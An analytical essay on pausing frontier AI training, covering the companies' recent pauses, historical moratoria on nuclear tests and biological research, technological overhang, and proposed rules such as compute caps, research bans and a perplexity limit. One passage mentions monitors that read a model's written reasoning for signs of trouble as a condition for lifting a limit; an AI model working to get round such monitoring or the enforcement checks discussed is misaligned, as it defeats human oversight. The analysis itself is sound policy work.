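Most of the evidence about the companies' pauses also comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October, gives some independent reason to believe that the company moved the run. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and listed this among the risks to its business. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, which is why even the critic at Tech Trenches believes that something was moved. But the prospectus does not show what the company would have done otherwise.

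It is harder to rule out that the delay was part of a normal cycle. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic had recently finished three models. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be such an egregious breach that an employee would probably expose it. That seems a fair point about an outright lie, but less so about a flexible schedule, since staff may honestly disagree about what the plan had been.

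An outside evaluator with access to the right records could settle part of the question. A frontier run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so it would be hard to hide from someone who could see what each cluster was doing. The evaluator could also check planning documents from before the decision to see whether November had been a firm date. Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. But Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators are not getting the full access that the promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

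The same problem affects OpenAI's account. The company did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

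Investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as a serious loss. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that a short pause with a likely end date need not drive away the investors who fund research. This is uncertain, though, because a widely used stock index added the company at the close of trading that day, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

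OpenAI has promised to publish the perplexity of its models regularly, which may provide better evidence. If it kept doing so during a longer pause, outsiders could see whether its best models were still improving, but not what it had learned to build. They also could not easily compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google because, as Pachocki concedes, each laboratory calculates perplexity in its own way.

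## What happened to theory when other fields stopped their experiments?

The AI companies' own pauses were too short to show what researchers do when they lose their most important experiments for years. Nuclear weapons scientists and some biologists have experienced such a loss, and they were mostly free to continue theory and smaller experiments.

How relevant these fields' experience is to AI depends on how far they could check a theory without the forbidden experiment, whether useful inputs such as computing power accumulated in the meantime, and whether they kept their funding and staff.

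### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year, but the moratorium lasted almost three years. Weapons laboratories could keep designing weapons during it.

*Livermore's Director Files*, a set of archival notes, quotes letters from directors of the Livermore weapons laboratory to government officials. Seven months before the testing moratorium, Edward Teller wrote that Livermore already had far more promising ideas than it could pursue. In July 1959, he hoped that more elaborate calculations and other substitutes for testing would allow one or perhaps two more generations of weapons, at least in some areas. By February 1960, the laboratory held that it could not develop some very important weapons based on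 really new ideas without tests. Harold Brown, Teller's successor, wrote in January 1961 that calculations and laboratory experiments had led to "very real and important but considerably diminished progress".

Both directors had reason to stress the harm, because they wanted to test again, but also the progress, because they had to convince officials that the laboratory was still worth its budget. Neither director estimated the size of the slowdown.

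A loss of designers doesn't explain this, because Livermore kept about the same number of people on weapons design and production engineering even as it cut its test staff from about 350 to 150. But in early 1960 nearly half of the weapons effort went into preparing existing designs for production. Staff also had to prepare for tests that might not resume, and Teller complained that this took resources from new designs. An AI company that didn't know when a pause would end might have the same problem.

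The laboratories got better at calculation. Livermore received a computer the size of a building in 1960 and began a major expansion of its computer facility to simulate tests. Campbell, Diven and colleagues report in *Field Testing* that the United States made substantial progress in mathematical modelling during the moratorium. But they add that small changes to a weapon have had unexpected effects that scientists discovered only in full-scale tests.

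Time's *The Atom*, an account from the period, says the scientists got everything they could out of old data and developed "new theories that lay useless without test confirmation". Some drifted into other fields. William Ogle, who had never missed an American test series, moved to nuclear rocket research. But "useless" is too strong, because the United States added weapons to its stockpile during the moratorium and proof-tested them only afterwards.

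The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and began a huge series two days later, so it must have prepared while the moratorium was still in force. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. The first took place ten days later, and at least 32 had followed by June 1962. According to Campbell and colleagues, atmospheric tests had to wait until the spring because the United States hadn't prepared for them. The United States then carried out 36 in the Pacific by November, in its largest testing operation ever.

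It is unclear how much progress this burst of testing produced. Some of the tests only confirmed that existing weapons worked, while others provided data for later missile warheads. A week before the Soviet announcement, only one of the devices Livermore wanted to test was ready. Nearly three years of theory had left the lab with plenty of ideas but few finished devices. An AI company, by contrast, could turn its ideas into a training run without manufacturing anything new.

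### From a partial ban to a complete one

A training pause would allow smaller runs, so in one respect it would be more like the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 than the moratorium. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts 828 underground tests at the Nevada site between October 1963 and September 1992, and the laboratories kept designing new weapons during that time. They continued even after a later treaty limited the size of underground explosions, much as a compute cap would limit the size of training runs.

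The American military had also asked for safeguards when the 1963 treaty was ratified, including strong laboratories and a strong underground test programme, so the government protected weapons research from the side effects of the ban. Supporters of an AI pause would probably not want capabilities research protected in the same way.

In 1992 the United States stopped its underground nuclear tests too. Until then, these tests had given designers their "definitive feedback", according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) describes a 1993 request for 15 more tests, the most the law allowed, including three for Britain. None of those tests took place.

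Instead, the laboratories combined computer simulation with inspections of existing weapons and experiments too small to cause a nuclear explosion. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) dates the first such underground experiment after the ban to July 1997. From 1995, the government also paid to make supercomputers improve faster than the computer industry's usual rate.

The laboratories consider this a success. Miller writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the United States has stayed confident in its weapons without nuclear tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* reports that the laboratory directors have certified every year for 27 years that they have no technical reason to test. Wallace adds in *Nuclear Weapons Testing* that none of the directors' annual letters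 has called for a return to testing, although President Trump has announced one, citing other countries. Outsiders can't check these judgements because the letters are highly classified, and the directors are assessing their own laboratories' work. Still, the laboratories have managed for decades without the tests proposed in 1993, so researchers who are about to lose an experiment may overestimate how much they need it.

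Simulation has mostly helped to maintain old designs. The National Academies describe a fundamental change in the American nuclear programme, from designing new weapons to looking after eight existing designs. Theory may have been able to produce new ones, but the Cold War had ended and the government no longer wanted many new weapons. The laboratories could also check their simulations against data from about a thousand earlier tests. AI researchers would likewise have plenty of data on models up to the current frontier, but none on larger ones.

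The laboratories also lost people and skills because of the long ban. By 1994 Livermore had lost about 800 weapons scientists and engineers (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Steeves lists the loss of experienced staff and the decay of equipment among the obstacles to testing again. The official target is now to be able to test within 36 months, although according to a 2011 government report, a small test for political reasons might take only six to ten months. In 1961 the first test came ten days after Kennedy's order. Safety rules and the growth of Las Vegas explain some of the difference, but a long pause can also make a backlog harder to use quickly.

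### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to put off some of this research until they understood the risks better. The request was voluntary and covered only certain kinds of experiments, although Heninger, who looked for overhang in other technologies, describes it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

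In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ruled out some experiments and recommended precautions for others. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued guidelines that the researchers it funded had to follow. The NIH later relaxed some of the guidelines, but Heninger notes that the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

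The field recovered quickly. In 1978 researchers used recombinant DNA to make human insulin in bacteria. But nobody knows whether they would have done so sooner without the pause. It lasted about seven months, which was probably too short to build up a large backlog or drive many people out of the field.

The halt to gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities in order to study them, lasted longer. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* mentions an earlier year-long moratorium on work with one bird flu virus. In October 2014, after several laboratory accidents, the US government stopped new funding for a wider group of experiments (NIH, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2014). The policy from the US health department (HHS) covered projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more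 contagious in mammals.

The pause exempted research on naturally occurring viruses, according to Instrument Business Outlook. The government only encouraged scientists to pause work that already had federal funding or didn't rely on it. HHS said NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might be affected, while Discover puts the number at 21. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 (NIH, 2017).

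Little is known about what happened after the pause. HHS has reviewed four projects under the rules that replaced it. Two had won funding before the pause, and when it stopped their planned experiments, the researchers used the money for other work under the same grants. Four projects don't look like a rush to catch up, but HHS counts only those referred to it for review, and the review may have discouraged some people.

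### How similar is AI?

| Case | Checking theory without the forbidden experiment | Inputs that piled up | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Partly possible | Better calculations, computers, untested designs | Designers stayed; test staff fell by more than half |
| Nuclear tests, after 1992 | Possible for existing designs; unclear for new ones | Enormous growth in computing power | Generous funding for simulation, but heavy early losses of staff |
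| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Difficult, though related experiments continued | Probably few, in so short a time | Probably stayed |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Difficult, though work on natural viruses continued | Unknown | Some grants moved to other work |
| AI training pause | Often possible on smaller models | Chips, if factories keep producing them | Would probably stay at first |

Theory would probably stall less during a training pause than it did at Livermore, unless the pause also banned medium-sized runs. A small language model is still a working language model whose loss researchers can measure directly, whereas weapons experiments without a nuclear explosion leave out what a full test measures.

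Computing power also plays a different role in AI. Faster computers helped the weapons laboratories replace tests but couldn't make the next explosion any larger. Extra AI chips would be useful both for small experiments during a pause and for bigger training runs afterward. None of the cases above has an input with both uses, so they may understate the risk of a jump in capabilities when a pause ends.

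### Heninger's search for overhang

Heninger looked for such jumps in two collections of data on technological progress, one with 21 case studies and the other with 135 entries. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. Where he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the field had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the growth. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

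Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very fast for two years. But they never quite returned to the old trend, and then progress paused again. Few people have ever spent much money on the record, and Heninger suspects that somebody would have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner if the field had been more important.

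The other candidates were weaker:

- Optical cables had a pause followed by a full catch-up, but the cause was technical, since the next generation needed three improvements at once.
- Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, whenever physicists found a new design after the old one had reached its limits.
- Alcohol production probably became more efficient during Prohibition in the United States. Heninger found no usable data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

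Heninger concluded that overhang is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all. He noted that even people who want to deregulate nuclear power hope for a tenfold fall in construction costs, while the 1960s trend, had it continued, would have cut them about a millionfold by now.

Heninger looked at several hundred graphs, but most technologies have never been through a long pause imposed from outside, and he doesn't say how many of his had. If only five or ten had, finding just one partial example of overhang would be unsurprising, even if overhang were fairly common after such pauses. In the earlier AI Impacts post, Stein-Perlman doubted that any great historical analogue exists. The graphs also track what people had built, so they can't show whether theory advanced during a pause.

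A reader suggested a better example, the naval treaties between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the construction of large warships, and the limits ended in 1936. Aircraft kept improving meanwhile, which made carriers far more powerful. By the reader's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War.

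Heninger found figures for total naval tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger known as Bean convinced him that the figures were unreliable, with some off by a factor of ten. Bean also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have built many ships in any war with Japan. Heninger decided that the example barely changed his conclusion.

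The war explains why the United States built so many ships, but the aircraft they carried were much better than those of 1922, partly because the treaties had not stopped anyone from improving aircraft. The reader also conceded that even with an overhang, a technology doesn't fully catch up after a pause.

The treaties didn't stop progress on the ships themselves either. According to a passage the reader quoted, the United States developed better technology to improve ships' performance within the weight limits. Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

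## Can a rule slow theoretical and algorithmic work?

The naval treaties limited the weight of warships but left engineers free to build better ships within the limit. A compute cap similarly leaves AI researchers free to improve their training methods. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that as methods improve, dangerous models take less compute to train, so a government that wants to stop anyone from building them has to keep lowering its cap. Smaller groups of chips also become enough to train such a model, so inspectors have to find and watch more of these groups.

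Suppose a cap forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations and nobody monitors groups of up to 16 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need six years to reach the cap, so at first these small groups hardly matter. If efficiency triples every year, the same group could train an equally capable model in eight months after two years of progress, and in four weeks after four years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, it could do so in three weeks after two years. Small runs may not benefit from every new method, so the actual times could be longer, but they would still fall.

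Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. He also thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a method. A government that had lost track of chips might still be able to find them, though with difficulty. He concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

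### Lowering the cap

The simplest response is to lower the cap as methods improve. This restricts the least research, because it allows all theoretical work and any experiment whose runs stay under the cap.

The government would have to know how fast to lower the cap, and the estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to 60-fold a year. After two years, a cap that started at 10²⁴ operations would need to be 1.1 × 10²³ on the lowest estimate and 2.8 × 10²⁰ on the highest, which is about a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-2. Companies keep their best methods secret, so officials would have to choose the rate with poor information. Progress also comes in jumps. A new design as useful as the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimate was worth about seven times more compute, would require nearly two years' worth of reductions at once. If the company that found it told nobody, the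 government wouldn't know that its cap was too high.

Enforcement would also get more intrusive. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for traffic from a training run spread over many sites, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. Neither measure would contain a dangerous model that somebody had already trained, because running a model takes only a few chips.

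A falling cap would eventually slow the algorithmic progress that makes lowering it necessary. A cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled out all eight of the 2024 innovations in Barnett's earlier study. Nobody has worked out whether this slowdown would come early enough for the cap to settle at a level governments could still enforce.

### Banning the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that restricts both computing and research. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, who include Barnett,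 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so much of the detailed case for restricting research comes from a single organisation.

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility.

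Article VIII then restricts four kinds of research:

- Better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would make it significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute it needs.
- Methods for training AI across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the compute thresholds.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

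An international body would divide this research into a controlled category, which could continue under monitoring, and a prohibited one. Member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The body could also extend the rules to approaches other than machine learning, such as AI modelled on the brain. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

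That boundary would be hard to apply. The Transformer paper tested its design only on translation and grammatical parsing, so an official reading it in 2017 could reasonably have classified it as work on an application. Officials would also have to decide whether a method like Muon, which by Moonshot's measurement halves the compute a model needs, counts as a "dramatic" reduction. They might have to decide before anyone had tried the method on a large model.

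Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary here because steady progress would gradually make the compute limits ineffective, a sudden advance might come without warning, and a different kind of AI might need far less compute. The last reason is close to Steven Byrnes's view that the field is missing the right algorithm.

Each country would have to set its own penalties, severe enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors would focus on the small group, which makes sense as long as few other people can do this work.

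To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's governing council approved the inspection by consensus. Because the United States and China would be the council's first members, each could apparently block an inspection of itself.

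*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help countries verify a research ban, including sting operations, registration of research plans and lie detectors. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to help most against secret projects. For known organisations, he prefers software that checks an organisation's code and its use of AI models for signs of forbidden research and passes only suspicious cases to a human. Several of the measures still need a lot of development, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

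### Limiting the model instead of the method

A limit on how good a model may be would cover gains from better methods as well as gains from larger runs. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed one in November 2026, based on *perplexity* and other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen in training. Researchers usually give its logarithm, which is the same as the loss:

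log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Suppose the model gave three such tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, is 0.77. Its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so on average its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

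OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code for the test, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column of the table converts OpenAI's values into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
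|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model given open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a minimum loss and not train models below it until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Until a model reached the limit, developers could do any research and train at any scale. They could also anticipate reaching the limit, because loss falls gradually during a run, and OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models.

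Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Companies test on different data and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their values hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress after pretraining, including the gains from reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, since some of the text is unpredictable.

The problem of comparing companies looks solvable. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a value of 0.819 for one of Microsoft's models. That value is directly comparable with OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies split text into tokens the same way. For other companies, Suleyman suggested measuring loss per byte instead of per token.

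It is hard to say how large a step a limit would allow, because the lowest possible value is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining error if the lowest possible value were 0.60, but only about a tenth if it were zero. Pachocki expects small reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible value, so a limit only slightly lower than the last could permit a big advance.

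The metric leaves out reasoning, which is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to stop capabilities from rising. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity score, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress until late 2025 with at most small breaches of the limit, assuming its chart is accurate. The proposal's "other measurements" would have to cover post-training, but Pachocki doesn't specify them. He also set no initial limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would verify compliance.

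Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would stay equally strict as algorithms improved, because a better method would only let a model reach the same perplexity with less compute. But as training required less compute, more developers could reach and cross the limit, so inspectors would still have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

### Restricting particular uses and companies

The AI Futures Project suggests, among other rules, requiring the leading US companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that research. They could use the remaining 5% to improve capabilities. Researchers could work on any theory they liked, and auditors would check how each company used its chips instead of judging its ideas.

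This could slow algorithmic work a great deal. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Capabilities research would then have the equivalent of a tenth of the company's compute, a fifth of what it had before. With the equal weights used earlier, research output would fall to 20% of normal at an elasticity of zero and to 52% at an elasticity of 2. The company would also have to fit its training runs into the same small share.

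A stricter rule would reserve all compute for customers. The AI Futures Project regards this as a temporary halt. It notes that companies might generate training data in advance and that people could keep making models cheaper to run.

Another of its rules would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer delay than the one Anthropic adopted. People could still look for better methods themselves, with help from older models. The more AI was speeding up research, the more difference the rule would make. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

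In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require companies to keep that risk below 1% a month. This would encourage companies to use a safer algorithm even if it needed ten times as much compute. But the estimates would be subjective, and both the companies and a hostile government could pressure the assessors.

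A pause could also target abilities. It might forbid models that can do AI research or design chips but allow specialised ones for biology, mathematics or materials science. Companies would have less reason to cheat because they could still develop products, and some of the money and staff now used to automate AI research could go to medicine instead. In Scher's example of such a rule, no more than 5% of a model's training data could be computer code, and the model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research.

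This kind of pause would be harder to enforce than a cap, because somebody would have to inspect the data and the training tasks. A company might argue, perhaps correctly, that its biology model needed practice in programming. Scher also notes that evaluators can't yet establish the limit of a model's abilities. A method that makes a biology model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, so researchers could advance the forbidden kind of AI without working on it.

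### Finding an idea and using it

A ban on using a method can be much easier to enforce than a ban on finding it. Scher describes a secret group that develops a new method on a few hidden chips. To get the full benefit, the group has to train a large model, but under the draft agreement all large clusters are monitored. Inspectors or their software would review the code for each run and reject any important method that wasn't already known. Scher and colleagues would similarly limit medium-sized runs to approved methods.

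| Rule | Can people still find better methods? | Can they use them in more capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling compute cap | Yes, until the cap reaches the size of their experiments | Only if the cap falls too slowly |
| Research ban | Only illegally, and mostly on small clusters | Not on monitored chips, if the review works |
| Perplexity limit | Yes | Up to the limit in pretraining, and freely in post-training |
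| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Yes, but with less compute | Yes, but with less compute |
| Nine-month delay for AI researchers | Yes, with people and older models | Yes |

A rule against using new methods limits how capable AI systems become, but unused methods still accumulate. A government that broke the agreement could use them in a secret data centre, where nobody reviews the code. Only a rule that slows the discovery of new methods keeps this backlog smaller.

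Researchers often learn how well a method works by using it at scale, as Moonshot did with Muon, so a rule against such use can also slow discovery.

### Objections to restricting research

Theoretical work leaves very little for an inspector to see. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. Someone working on a completely different kind of AI might need only a few colleagues and ordinary computers.

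Scher replies that a ban doesn't have to catch everyone. Most people obey the law, investors avoid illegal projects, and researchers tend to leave records of their experiments. He informally guesses that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency would normally triple every year, a ninefold gain takes two years. Under Scher's guess, the same gain would take 20 to 200 years if progress slowed in proportion to effort, or 6 to 20 years if it slowed only with the square root of effort, as it would if researchers often duplicate each other's work. So a ban could slow progress substantially even if many people violated it.

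But Scher calls his guess speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. A secret project normally has to recruit rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the work, such a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. A research ban would therefore be much easier to enforce before AI can automate research than afterwards.

Restrictions could also slow safety research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty separating it from capabilities research, because companies know more than their regulators and most projects probably contribute to both. It proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might avoid testing safety methods on their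 best systems, for fear of revealing how those systems work.

The draft agreement takes the opposite approach and forbids publishing prohibited research. Publishing safety results discourages a company from seeking a private advantage, but it also gives every useful discovery to developers elsewhere, including those who ignore the rules. A government that wanted both policies would have to decide, for each paper, whether the benefit to safety outweighed the help to capabilities.

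Banning publication also restricts free speech. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also mention the export rules that held back private use of cryptography until 1996. That precedent also counts against such rules, since encryption later became a routine part of consumer software. Machine learning has many more ordinary uses than bomb design, so a similar rule would affect many more people.

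Scher warns that governments might abuse such powers, using the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence they could control might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps only one to ten people would be in charge of it. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but other people would be accepting a sure loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a danger they consider remote.

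Finally, the work could move abroad or continue in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Barnett adds that researchers could relocate to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes even if they have nothing to hide. He is somewhat reassured by the small number of leading researchers, because other countries might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project.

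Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. An international centre founded in 1994 funded peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists so they would be less tempted to help other countries build weapons. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading AI companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year, about what OpenAI alone spent on research and development compute in 2024. The offer wouldn't win over researchers who care more about building advanced AI than about money.
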